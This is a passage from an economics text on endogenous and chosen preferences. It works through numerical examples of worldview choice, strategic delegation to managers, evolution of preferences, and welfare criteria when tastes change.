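If she keeps worldview 1, she will go to the club, which her present and future selves both value at 6. If she adopts worldview 2, she will go to the opera, which her future self will value at 10 but her present self values at 1, so it is worth 10(1 − λ) + λ to her. This exceeds 6 only if λ is below 4/9. A holder of worldview 2 never converts to worldview 1, whatever her λ, because the club can't be worth more than 6 to her and the opera is already worth 10.

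The weighted average she could have used for her season ticket gives a different answer. It scores both evenings by both functions, so the club counts for 6λ + 3(1 − λ), and she should buy the ticket if λ is below 7/12. In the chosen-preferences model, she is harder to convert because the club counts for the full 6: if she stays there, she will keep the worldview under which she likes it.

She can also hold a mixture. Let ω be the weight on worldview 1, so that an evening x is worth

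$$U(\omega,x)=\omega\,u_1(x)+(1-\omega)\,u_2(x).$$

She goes to the club if ω is above 7/12. In choosing her next worldview at λ = 0.8, however, she compares

$$10-7.2\,\omega\;\;\text{(adopt worldview 2)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad 3.6+2.4\,\omega\;\;\text{(adopt worldview 1)}.$$

These are equal at ω = 2/3. If she puts more than two thirds of her weight on worldview 1, she moves entirely to it, and if she puts less, she moves entirely to worldview 2. A woman with ω = 0.6 still prefers the club tonight but will adopt worldview 2 for next year.

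She never chooses an intermediate worldview, because once she knows that she will go to the opera, she may as well adopt the worldview that lets her enjoy it most. Doing so raises her future self's valuation without changing her present self's. Two friends with weights of 0.65 and 0.70 will therefore end up with opposite worldviews, even though they now agree about almost everything.

Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that a person who holds a self-confirming worldview will keep it if λ is high enough, though still below 1. A worldview is self-confirming if a single act is best by its standards and that act yields more utility by those standards than by the standards of any other worldview. Worldview 1 is self-confirming because the club is worth 6 by its standards and only 3 by those of worldview 2. This explains how someone can keep a worldview while knowing that another would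 make her happier.

### Conversion by steps

A woman who loves the folk club would gain little from worldview 2, because it would make her despise the evenings she now spends there. Suppose instead that she could adopt a worldview under which she enjoys every kind of music and values the club at 9 and the opera at 10. She would be happier than under worldview 1 whatever she does. Bernheim and colleagues show that she will end up holding this worldview however inflexible she is, as long as λ is below 1. If λ is high enough, she will move to it gradually.

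The table follows a woman with λ = 0.5 over long periods, perhaps a decade each, so that β is also 0.5.

| Period | Weight on worldview 1 | Where she goes | Value by her worldview then | Value by worldview 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Club | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.42 | Club | 7.75 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | Club | 8.5 | 6 |
| 3 onwards | 0 | Opera | 10 | 1 |

At the start, she would most like to enjoy the club more and never go to the opera. If she reduces the weight on worldview 1 to 1/6 (0.17), she will enjoy the club as much as she can while still preferring it. But she foresees that a self with that weight will care too little about worldview 1 to stop there and will adopt the new worldview completely. So she first moves to 0.42, which gives her two more decades at the club instead of one. She ends up spending her evenings in a way that she valued at 1 when she started. With λ at 0.8, the same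 conversion takes eight periods instead of three because each self tries harder to put off the opera.

In this equilibrium, each self correctly predicts what later selves will do, which depends only on the worldview they hold. The first self would want a promise that bound every self to stop at 0.17, if anyone could enforce it.

A happier outlook can also lead her to adopt a worldview that she would otherwise have refused. At λ = 0.5 she turns down the art worldview, because it would give her 5.5 a period and she already has 6. But if there is also an intermediate worldview, under which the club is worth 8 and the opera 9, she can partly adopt it and enjoy the club more while she keeps going there. Bernheim and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which she passes through mixtures of her old worldview and the intermediate one before adopting the final one. With these numbers and β at 0.5,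 her weight on worldview 1 falls to 0.56, then to 0.17 and then to zero, when she adopts the art worldview. She initially values the whole path at 12.6, and staying where she was at 12. The construction works if both acts are worth more under the intermediate worldview than the favourite act is under the old one, and less than the favourite act is under the final one. It shows that such a path can occur, but not that it is the only equilibrium.

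Foresight can also make her avoid the intermediate worldview. Suppose opera is worth −16 instead of 1 under worldview 1, and the club is worth slightly more than opera under the intermediate worldview, at 8 against 7. If these were the only two worldviews, she would adopt the intermediate one at once and keep going to the club. But if the art worldview is also available, a woman with the intermediate worldview and λ = 0.5 will go on to adopt the art worldview, because doing so is worth 8.5 to her. With β at 0.9, the original woman foresees this and keeps some weight on worldview 1 for more than ten periods. People reason the same way when they refuse to compromise on a small point because of where it might lead.

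A naive chooser assumes she will keep whichever worldview she adopts next. Suppose a choral society offers another way to spend the evening and has its own worldview.

| Worldview | Folk club | Choral society | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Singing | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Art | 3 | 6 | 10 |

At λ = 0.5 a woman with the company worldview rejects the art worldview, which is worth 5.5 to her, but accepts the singing worldview, which is worth 6.5. Once she has the singing worldview, the art worldview is worth 8.5 to her, so she accepts the worldview she would not have adopted directly. Bernheim and colleagues prove that each time a naive chooser changes worldview, she values the act she then chooses more than she valued the last one (here 6, then 8, then 10). She therefore never returns to a worldview she has left and, with a finite number of acts, must eventually settle. The proof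 assumes that, for every act, a person with the worldview that makes it most enjoyable would choose it. The music lover in the drift example violates this assumption, because she enjoys the club more than anyone and still goes to the opera.

### Rigidity, closures and unwanted evenings

So far λ has been fixed, but Bernheim and colleagues also let a person choose it for her next self, within limits. When one worldview makes her happier than another whatever she does, anyone who chooses to stay on the club side of the line for another period also makes her next self as inflexible as possible, because a stubborn successor will put off the opera for longer. A person who is inflexible enough to begin with does choose to stay, whereas a more flexible one may convert at once and have no reason to make her next self stubborn. The result suggests an unusual explanation of dogmatism, that people adopt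 it as a precaution when they can feel their views starting to change.

Experiences that a person cannot avoid also matter, because her worldview affects how much she enjoys them. Suppose she works as an usher and has to hear half an evening of opera for every free evening. If she spends the free evening at the club, her total happiness is 6.5 under worldview 1 and 8 under worldview 2, so she is now happier under worldview 2 whatever she chooses. At λ = 0.8 she would not have converted without this job, but with it she gradually moves towards worldview 2. The threshold is a third of an evening of opera for each free evening.

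A temporary closure can have permanent effects. Suppose that at λ = 0.8 and β = 0.9, the club shuts for a known number of years and she has to spend her evenings at the opera. If the closure will last a year, she keeps most of her weight on worldview 1 and returns to the club when it reopens. If it will last 13 years or more, she adopts worldview 2 immediately and never goes back. Holding out would leave her at least 1.2 a year worse off while the club was shut, and the 3.2 a year she would gain after it reopened is too distant to make up for this. A subsidy or tax large enough to determine her choice for the same period would have the same effect.

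When nobody knows how long the restriction will last, an art lover may adapt gradually. If she can go only to the folk club and the opera house has some chance of reopening each year, there is an equilibrium in which she shifts her weight towards worldview 1 over time. She returns to her old worldview if the opera house reopens soon, but no longer wants to if it reopens late.

These results suggest a way to test the chosen-preferences model against habit models. Both predict that a long closure will change people's tastes, but in habit models the change comes from the evenings people have already spent, and in the chosen-preferences model it comes from the evenings they expect. If two women have each been shut out for a month and only one expects the closure to last for years, they should already differ under the chosen-preferences model. But a foresighted habit-former would also react to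 the news, as the households studied by Hussam and colleagues did before their monitoring began. The models differ more sharply in how the women judge evenings they are not having. A habit-former who has spent one month at the opera has had only a month's training, however long she expects the closure to last.

### Decisions that justify themselves

Some decisions change people in ways that they cannot foresee at all. Heifetz and Minelli (2015), in *Aspiration Traps*, have in mind choices that a person makes once, such as where to live or how long to study. In their model she makes such a choice e at a cost c(e). Some process that she doesn't understand then gives her an attitude b(e), and she goes on to choose the best everyday action x for someone with that attitude. Her decision is self-justifying if she doesn't regret it afterwards:

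$$u_e\big(x(e,b(e)),b(e)\big)-c(e)\;\geq\;u_{e'}\big(x(e',b(e)),b(e)\big)-c(e')\quad\text{for every } e'.$$

The same attitude b(e) appears on both sides. When she looks back at the alternative e′, she correctly works out what she would have done there with her current attitude, but doesn't consider that her attitude would have been different.

In Heifetz and Minelli's example, a woman divides her time between a safe job that yields 1 and a risky job that yields 2 in good times. Good and bad times are equally likely, and her utility is the logarithm of her earnings. Without education, the risky job yields 0 in bad times. She judges the odds correctly, spends all her time in the safe job and has a utility of 0. A little education, at a cost of 0.01, raises the risky job's yield in bad times to 0.1. It also makes her optimistic, so she thinks good times have a 70% chance. She then puts 47%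 of her time into the risky job and expects a utility of 0.09. Both decisions are self-justifying. Heifetz and Minelli call staying uneducated an aspiration trap, because the woman would be happier if she studied and would not regret studying.

But her happiness depends on a mistake. At the true odds, the educated woman's plan is worth about −0.09, less than the 0 she would have had with no education. She has escaped from a trap only if her optimism counts as part of her welfare. Heifetz and Minelli add a third option, with e at 0.33, which they say would make her happier still but leave her regretting the expense. With the rounded figures they print, though, she would narrowly approve of it, at 0.188 against 0.187 for the cheaper education. So the example doesn't show that the happiest choice can fail to be self-justifying, although the definition allows it.

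A self-justifying decision may not exist. If there are only two places to live, and living in either makes people long for the other, everyone will regret their choice. Heifetz and Minelli prove that such a decision exists when the possible choices form a continuous range, attitudes vary smoothly with the choice and the utility functions have the usual shapes.

Both lives in the opera-goer's table are self-justifying, since a woman with the company worldview approves of the club and a woman with the art worldview approves of the opera. A woman who stays at the club might therefore be in an aspiration trap, or she might be a chooser with λ above 4/9 who has considered the art worldview and turned it down. Her behavior is the same in both cases. The trapped woman might go to the opera if someone convinced her of how much she would come to love it, but the chooser has already taken that into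 account.

### What λ is, and whether anyone can choose a worldview

Bernheim and colleagues describe mindset flexibility, represented by λ, as a trait like patience. Letting people choose λ would explain some of the differences between them, but it requires limits on λ that themselves need explaining. At λ = 0, a person judges each period by the worldview she will hold in it, so all her selves agree and she behaves like someone in Hayashi's model who accepts her successor's utility as it stands. At λ = 1, she judges everything by her present worldview and wants only successors who will act on it, which is a case of goal preservation. At values in between, she gives some weight to tastes she doesn't yet have, but the model doesn't specify how much weight they should get.

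One of the proofs suggests a way to measure λ. If changing a worldview has a fixed cost, people will do it in response to large gains and losses but not small ones. Someone who can adapt to whatever happens has less to fear from a big gamble, so she should be less averse to risk when the stakes are high. Bernheim and colleagues show that this difference in risk aversion between small and large gambles shrinks as λ rises. An economist could in principle estimate λ from people's choices among small and large gambles, but would also need to know how costly it is for them to adapt.

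Comparing utilities across worldviews is a more serious problem, as it was for the season ticket. Doubling both numbers in the art worldview would raise the threshold for λ, below which the club-goer converts, from 0.44 to 0.74, and subtracting 5 from both would stop her from ever converting. Any claim that one worldview is happier than another whatever a person does depends entirely on such comparisons. Observing a conversion doesn't show which numbers are right, because a flexible woman with the original numbers and a much less flexible one with the doubled numbers could both convert. Hayashi's result on rescaling explains why choices alone are so unhelpful here. Asking people how happy they are before and after a conversion would give other evidence, as long as the conversion hasn't also changed what they mean by "happy".

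It is also doubtful that people can adopt a worldview simply because it would benefit them. The basic model lets a person take up any mixture for the next period without penalty. Someone might be able to decide to look on the bright side in this way. This is much less plausible for someone who thinks opera is a waste of public money, because her worldview includes a claim she thinks is true, and she can't stop believing it just because disbelief would be more pleasant. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to begin by attending masses, but that method is slower and doesn't always work.

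The version of the model with a fixed cost of changing partly answers this objection. The other models restrict the choice more directly. In Boissonnet and his colleagues' model, a person can revise only the attributes she has become aware of, and in Hayashi's, she must acquire new tastes with the time and money she has. The evidence on patience is not encouraging for adults, at least after a one-day course. If worldviews change mainly through what people do, the club-goer who wants to love opera will first have to attend many performances while she still values each evening at 1.

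## Tastes adopted because other people respond to them

The club-goer considering whether to learn to love opera must decide how much the tastes she would acquire should count. She can skip that question if other people would notice a new taste and treat her differently, in a way that leaves her better off even by the tastes she already has.

### Revenge and conscience

Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's deposit of 200, and recovering it in court would cost the tenant 300. A tenant who cares only about money won't sue, so a landlord who knows this keeps the deposit.

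Now suppose she hates being cheated so much that fighting back is worth 150 to her. Giving up still costs her 200, but suing now costs only 300 − 150 = 150, so she would sue. By keeping the deposit, the landlord gains 200 if she gives up and loses 300 if she sues. If he knows about her temper, he returns the deposit. She never goes to court and ends up 200 richer than a calmer tenant.

Thomas Schelling described the value of such commitments in 1960. The tenant's temper works by changing what someone else does, whereas the opera-goer left a deposit with a friend to constrain her own later choices.

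Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes helps in situations that require trust. Frank was interested in problems that people can solve only by committing to do something that will later seem unattractive. For example, the owner of a distant shop can't watch the manager and so wants someone who won't steal even when nobody would find out.

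Frank notes in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that if cheats could cheat only each other, they would earn very little and honest people should have displaced them long ago. He argues that both survive because honesty can be detected, but only at a cost. Suppose two honest partners earn 5 each from a venture and two cheats earn 2 each. A cheat with an honest partner earns 8 and leaves the partner with nothing. An honest person can pay 1 to find out who else is honest and deal only with them, which leaves her with 4. Without checking, she earns 5h on average, where h is the share of honest people.

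Checking is therefore worthwhile if h is below 0.8. Honest people then earn 4 while cheats, left with each other, earn 2, so honesty spreads if people copy whoever does better. Above 0.8, honest people stop checking and cheats prosper. The share of honest people therefore settles at about 80%. If checking were free, cheats would disappear, and if it cost more than 3, honest people would disappear. Both types earn the same when 80% of people are honest, so a purely self-interested person would gain from a conscience only when the share was lower.

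### A bonus for the manager

Firms are a simpler case because the owner chooses the objective and a separate manager pursues it. John Vickers studied this case in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd studied it in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $12-q_1-q_2$ and the first firm's profit is

$$\pi_1=(12-q_1-q_2)\,q_1.$$

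Given $q_2$, firm 1's best output is $(12-q_2)/2$. When both firms follow this rule, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now the first owner pays her manager a bonus of $b_1$ for every unit sold and lowers his salary to match, so that his total pay stays the same. The manager maximizes $\pi_1+b_1q_1$, which raises his best output to $(12+b_1-q_2)/2$. The rival's manager has no bonus but knows about this one, so he expects a larger output and reduces his own. Solving the two rules together gives

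$$q_1=4+\tfrac23 b_1,\qquad q_2=4-\tfrac13 b_1,\qquad \pi_1=16+\tfrac43 b_1-\tfrac29 b_1^2.$$

The first firm's profit is highest when $b_1$ is 3. It then produces 6, its rival produces 3, and the price is 3. The first firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. The owner, who cares only about profit, earns more by employing someone who also cares about sales.

If the other owner pays a bonus of $b_2$, the first firm's profit becomes

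$$\pi_1=\left(4-\frac{b_1+b_2}{3}\right)\left(4+\frac{2b_1-b_2}{3}\right),$$

and her best bonus is $3-b_2/4$. Both owners are doing the best they can when each sets 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 at a price of 2.4 and earns only 11.52.

| First firm's bonus | Second firm's bonus | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 17.92 | 10.24 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 10.24 | 17.92 |
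| 2.4 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

Each owner earns more by paying the bonus, whether or not the other owner does, but both earn less when both pay it than when neither does. Their customers gain because the price falls from 4 to 2.4. Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017) found in *The Bargaining–sales‐delegation Game* that this dilemma can disappear if owners and managers bargain over the contract.

All these figures are profits, which the owner wanted before she wrote the contract. She doesn't have to compare her own utility with the manager's or choose a weight λ for his point of view. If a person adopts a taste for the same reason, her present utility function is enough to justify the choice.

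The bonus works only because the rival's manager knows about it. If it were secret, the rival would go on producing 4 while the first manager, with a bonus of 3, produced 5.5, and the first firm's profit would fall from 16 to 13.75. The tenant's temper also helps her only if the landlord knows about it. If he doesn't, he keeps the deposit and she sues, which leaves her 100 poorer than if she had given up.

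Fershtman and Judd's contract rewards a mixture of profit and revenue instead of units sold. If production costs nothing, profit and revenue are the same and the mixture changes nothing, but when production is costly, it also makes managers produce more. Fershtman and Judd find that the effect reverses if firms sell different products and compete by setting prices. Owners then discourage sales, so each manager charges more, which encourages the other to charge more too, and both firms earn higher profits at their customers' expense. The distortion disappears when there are very many firms, and a monopolist has no reason for it because it has no rival to influence.

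The first owner could also earn 18 by ordering her manager to produce exactly 6. But if demand is uncertain, she would want him to adjust output, which a fixed order prevents. Changing his objective commits him to being aggressive and still lets him respond to what he learns about demand.

### When selection does the choosing

People may have such tastes without having chosen them. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari helped to establish in 1992, people act on their preferences, and the material payoffs from their actions determine which preferences spread. For instance, successful people may have more children who share their tastes, or more imitators. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lists Becker and Frank among the forerunners, and argues that the approach is incomplete unless it considers how preferences affect who deals with whom.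 Frank's honest people do well because they find each other.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that when others can see people's preferences, selection almost never favours those who simply maximize their material payoffs. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every type of bias, some amount of the bias raises a person's payoff.

The firms show why. A small bonus changes the first firm's profit in two ways:

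$$\frac{d\pi_1}{db_1}=\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial q_1}\frac{dq_1}{db_1}+\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial q_2}\frac{dq_2}{db_1}.$$

The first term is the effect of the firm's own change in output. It is zero at the start because the firm was already producing the most profitable amount, and a slight departure from it costs almost nothing. The second term is the effect of the rival's response, which is (−4) × (−1/3) = 4/3. A bonus of 0.3 would therefore cost the firm only 0.02 if it were secret, but earns it an extra 0.38 if the rival knows about it.

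The second term is zero only by coincidence, which is why the result is so general. But the term may be positive or negative, so the helpful bias may be altruism in one game and spite in another. The argument also requires choices that people can vary by small amounts. The tenant, however, can only sue or not sue, so a temper worth 50 to her would change nothing, because she would still give up unless it were worth more than 100.

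A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), works out which biases selection leads to. It uses a game in which each player chooses a bias and receives the resulting material payoff. If repeatedly removing biases that always do worse than some other bias leaves only one, selection leads to that bias from any starting population that includes every bias.

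They apply this to overconfidence. In a version with numbers, two people choose efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the first receives $(12-kx_2-x_1)x_1$. If k is positive, each person's effort reduces the return on the other's, and if it is negative, it raises that return. Someone whose overconfidence is b overestimates the return on each unit of her own effort by b. Selection then leads to

$$b^*=\frac{12k^2}{4+2k-k^2}.$$

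| k | Overconfidence selection leads to | Payoff if nobody is biased | Payoff at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| −0.5 | 1.09 | 64 | 66.6 |

As k approaches 1, the game becomes the one between the two firms, and overconfidence approaches 2.4, the bonus that the owners chose. Selection then leaves both players worse off, although nobody planned it. But when k is negative, overconfidence benefits both players, because each one's extra effort helps the other.

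### Tastes that others see sometimes or never

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) study pairs of people who see each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. If nobody can see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, meaning neither player could earn more by changing only their own action. In the example with the firms, a secret bonus of b lowers profit by b²/4, so owners who pay no bonus do best and selection removes the bonus.

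If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, however, Dekel and colleagues find that a stable outcome must be efficient. This is compatible with the overconfidence result, where both players ended up worse off, because Heifetz and colleagues let players differ only in how much of one bias they have, while Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences. Newcomers might then treat ordinary people as everyone else does but cooperate when they recognize each other. In a population of firms that earn 11.52 each, newcomers could produce 4.8 against ordinary firms and only 3 against each other. They would earn 18 each when they met and no less than the others otherwise, so they would spread.

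Such newcomers can gain an advantage even if they rarely recognize each other. If profit-maximizing firms each produce 4 and earn 16, newcomers who also produce 4 except when they recognize each other earn slightly more on average. An equilibrium that is stable when nobody can see preferences may therefore become unstable when people can see them in one meeting out of a thousand.

Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this fragility depends on how informative the signal is. If it is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one where any player who acts differently does worse) stays stable however often the signal arrives. For example, a newcomer who produces 3 earns 18 if the other firm is also a newcomer, but only 15 if it is an ordinary firm producing 4. Cutting her output to 3 beats the usual 16 only if she thinks the chance of facing another newcomer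 is above one-third. While newcomers are rare, an almost uninformative signal can't raise her estimate that high.

Partial visibility mostly affects the size of a bias like the bonus. Suppose the rival's manager sometimes learns about the bonus and otherwise assumes there is none, and the first manager knows whether he has found out. If he finds out half the time, her best bonus is about 1.4 and it raises her firm's profit from 16 to about 16.5. If he finds out one time in ten, her best bonus is about 0.27 and the gain is only 0.02. Heifetz and colleagues prove, for their overconfidence example, that selection does not remove biases when people see each other's preferences with some error, provided the error has an upper limit. So a bias can survive even when others see it poorly, but it may be too small to matter much.

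### Faking the taste

If a known temper gets tenants their deposits back, calm tenants have a reason to fake one. Any tenant can threaten to sue, so a sensible landlord ignores the threat unless he has other evidence of the tenant's temper. Blushing is useful to honest people because few people can blush, or stop blushing, on purpose.

The argument can hold even when imitation is possible. Heifetz and colleagues consider a version in which people can exaggerate their bias, with a penalty that grows with the square of the exaggeration, and biases still persist. But mimicry may be a greater threat to kindness and fairness. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that more flexible strategies, including those of mutants who imitate the existing population and cooperate only with each other, undermine earlier conclusions that concern for others can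 be stable. It suggests that such strategies may be hard to learn and carry out, which would protect simpler tastes.

The evidence is mixed on whether people can detect each other's dispositions. In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk in groups of three for up to half an hour. Each participant then played a prisoner's dilemma once, in private, with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. Those expected to defect did so about twice as often as participants in general. This supports Frank's argument, but some groups could discuss the game and promise to cooperate, so participants may have been judging the sincerity of a promise rather than a lasting trait.

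People are much worse at detecting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about two hundred studies and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Most of these judgements were about strangers, often based on a short recording.

This difference can change the landlord's decision. If he keeps the deposit, he gains 200 if the tenant doesn't sue and loses 300 if she does, so he should return it only if he thinks the chance that she will sue is at least 40%. Suppose one tenant in five would sue. A test that is right 54% of the time can raise his estimate only from 20% to 23%, so he keeps the deposit even from a tenant who seems furious. An impression that doubled his estimate to 40% would be just enough to justify returning it. The tenant's record in earlier disputes would probably influence him more than either.

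### Changing back

Even a real change of tastes may not affect how others behave if the agent can undo it. Once the rival's manager has settled on producing 3, the first owner would gain by canceling the bonus, because her manager would then produce 4.5 instead of 6 and the firm would earn 20.25 instead of 18. But a rival who expects the cancellation ignores the bonus and keeps producing 4, and the first firm is back to earning 16. The owner therefore benefits from a contract she can't easily change. Fershtman and Judd assume that firms rarely alter managers' contracts, so rivals have time to learn about them. They also mention that an owner can hire people already known to have the right inclinations. This helps because rewriting a manager's contract can't remove his love of selling.

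A person who changes her own taste has no separate owner to change it back. Once the landlord has kept the deposit, the tenant with a temper wants to sue, and by her present tastes she has no reason to calm down. If she did, she would give up and lose 200, which she considers worse than the 150 that suing costs her. But if she still cares only about money underneath and can switch her temper off at will, she is in the same position as the owner. She will switch it off as soon as the landlord refuses to pay, because that saves her 100. A landlord who knows this will keep the deposit, however angry she is.

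## Judging welfare when tastes change

Welfare economics ranks policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. If a government's policy changes those preferences along with people's circumstances, the ranking is incomplete until we say which preferences count. The tenant didn't have this problem, because she had wanted money all along and could judge her temper by how much it saved her. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have kept assuming fixed preferences for so long.

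Policies do seem to have such effects. In *Endogenous Green Preferences*, Vora and Zappala used surveys from 38 countries to compare people of different ages within the same country and year. People who had lived under stricter environmental policies in early adulthood were more supportive of such policies later in life. Some may have learned that the policies were less of a nuisance than they had feared. But if their tastes changed too, economists would still have to choose which tastes to use when judging welfare, even with better information.

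### Two towns

Suppose a government can leave a thousand families in a coastal town or move them to a town in the mountains. The families will soon acquire the tastes of whichever town they live in. Let θ(x) be the tastes that people acquire by living with outcome x, and let $y \succ_{\theta(x)} x$ mean that people with those tastes prefer y to x. An outcome passes its own test if the people who live with it prefer it to the alternative.

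| Case | People with coastal tastes prefer | People with mountain tastes prefer | Outcomes that pass their own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The coast | The mountains | Both |
| B | The mountains | The coast | Neither |
| C | The coast | The coast | The coast |

In case A, residents will be content with whatever the government does, so it can always cite their contentment afterwards to justify its choice. In case B, the families will wish the government had done the opposite, whatever it does. Only case C is easy to judge, as in von Weizsäcker's example of someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, and who prefers Paris even more strongly after moving there.

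The government could go by the tastes the families have before the decision. It would then leave them on the coast in case A and move them to the mountains in case B. But in case B, once they have mountain tastes, the government would have to move them back under the same rule. If it instead went by the tastes they would have after a move, it would reject every move in case B, but the problem would arise in case A, where it would approve a move in either direction.

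The second rule also favours whoever is best at changing people's tastes. Education, the subject of Herbert Gintis's 1974 paper on welfare criteria with endogenous preferences, shows the danger. A school that taught children to be content with dull, badly paid work would be judged a success by its graduates' tastes.

### Requiring both tastes to agree

Economists have discussed the problem at least since Harsanyi (1953), in *Welfare economics of variable tastes*. One cautious response is to call y better than x only if people would say so both before and after the change:

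$$y \succ_{\theta(x)} x \quad\text{and}\quad y \succ_{\theta(y)} x.$$

Under this rule, the coast is the better choice in case C, and cases A and B are left undecided. Leaving some cases undecided might be acceptable in a rule that never overrules anyone, but the rule has a worse defect when there are three towns. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets of goods, which also works with towns.

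| Tastes formed in | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coast | Mountains | Coast | City |
| The mountains | City | Mountains | Coast |
| The city | Coast | City | Mountains |

A series of moves can end where it began even if each move is an improvement by both the old tastes and the new ones. For example, families on the coast might want to move to the mountains. Once there, they want to move to the city, and from the city they want to move back to the coast. After each move, they are glad they made it. Requiring all three sets of tastes to agree removes the cycle, but then none of the three places can be ranked above another.

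Harsanyi's later work suggests a way to answer case A. He thought that people compare others' welfare by imagining having their tastes as well as their circumstances. The government would ask whether it is better to be a coastal person on the coast or a mountain person in the mountains. Formally, it would rank pairs (x, θ(x)) instead of outcomes alone. But a coastal person and a mountain person might rank those pairs differently. Harsanyi believed that they would agree if they knew enough about what causes people's tastes. If so, their shared ranking is a fixed metapreference, and it is just as hard to observe as the one Stigler and Becker relied on.

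### Chains of improvement

Von Weizsäcker compares the two towns indirectly. He asks whether a person could get from one situation to the other by steps, each of which she would welcome at the time, as her tastes changed. If such a chain leads from x to y but none leads from y to x, he counts y as better. This makes sense only if no chain leads back to where it started.

He therefore studies what he calls adaptive preferences, which are biased towards whatever a person already has:

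$$\text{if } y \succ_{\theta(x)} x, \text{ then } y \succ_{\theta(y)} x.$$

If a person used to x would choose y over x, she must still prefer y to x once she is used to y. Case A satisfies this condition and case B violates it. Fixed tastes satisfy it as a special case. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that when past consumption influences preferences, a chain of improvements never leads back to its starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive.

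Pollak's consumer with a habit of eating in restaurants illustrates the method. She ranks combinations of meals and other things by a score, which is her net meals (this year's meals minus half of last year's) times the units of other things. This gives the same ranking as the sum of logarithms used earlier. She is used to 40 meals and 100 units of other things, which score (40 − 20) × 100 = 2,000.

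Someone offers her 80 meals and 32 units of other things instead. This scores 60 × 32 = 1,920, so she refuses. If she had been used to 80 meals, she would have refused to go back to 40, because 40 would only just cover her habit. So this is case A again. But she will accept the same offer if it comes in two stages.

| Meals, other things | Score when she accepts it | Score once she is used to it | Long-run function V (thousands) |
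|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 100 | | 2,000 | 160 |
| 60, 52 | 2,080 | 1,560 | 187 |
| 80, 32 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 205 |

No chain of steps that she welcomes leads back. Suppose a step multiplies her meals by r and other things by s. She welcomes it only if (2r − 1)s is above 1. Since r² is never smaller than 2r − 1, r²s must then be above 1 as well. So each step she welcomes raises the function

$$V(x,z)=x^2z,$$

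where x is meals and z is other things. V is also this consumer's long-run utility function, which describes what she buys once her habits have settled.

Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, proves that under certain conditions such a function, V, exists for any number of goods. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when a chain of improvements leads from x to y, and V also describes how people respond to lasting changes in prices. He had proved a version for two goods in 1971, but many theorists thought it couldn't be extended, and nobody pursued it. Economists could use the result to estimate V from long-run demand and then apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

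The conditions are demanding. Preferences have to vary smoothly, more of everything has to be better, and a person's long-run choices must not depend on the tastes she starts with. The three towns show that adaptive tastes alone are not enough. Tastes there are adaptive, but the chain of improvements is circular because there is nowhere to live between the towns. The last condition excludes cases like the two friends with nearly identical worldviews who settled on opposite ones. If people's long-run choices depend on their initial tastes, a chain of improvements may lead them to a choice that is better than anything nearby but worse than something further away.

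Pollak, who returned to the welfare economics of endogenous tastes in 1978, showed that the long-run function need not exist. Even when it does, it is unclear what it measures. In the table, V rises with each step while the score of what she is used to falls from 2,000 to 1,280. If the scores are comparable over time, as they are in most habit models, each offer pleases her for a year and then leaves her worse off than before. V still rises because it records which offers she accepts.

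People may instead enjoy a given basket most once they have adapted to it. Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof that in this case a person can never return to where she began, because her utility rises when she accepts a step and rises again, or at least does not fall, as she adapts. This assumption fits someone training her ear for opera much better than someone getting used to restaurants. Choices don't reveal how utilities compare across different habits, so we can't tell from her choices or from V which description is right.

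Von Weizsäcker adds an Improvement Axiom to get from "she would accept each step" to "she is better off". He assumes that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change, provided they don't expect the sequence to lead back to where they started. He considers this a weak assumption, and it means he doesn't have to weigh a person's successive selves against one another. The axiom is reasonable for someone who has no idea what she will want in ten years. But if the woman in the example foresees both offers, she may refuse the first, because by her present tastes the final bundle rates 1,920 and her present one 2,000.

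The axiom becomes stronger when a policy affects many people. Von Weizsäcker requires that nobody's path include an unwelcome step, and he concedes that this is enough only if people don't mind their neighbours gaining much more than they do.

### Relying on choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid the question of which tastes are the right ones. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define an unambiguous choice relation:

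$$x\,P^{*}\,y \quad\text{if people never choose } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available.}$$

Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles. They also show that no other criterion makes finer distinctions without sometimes overruling people's choices.

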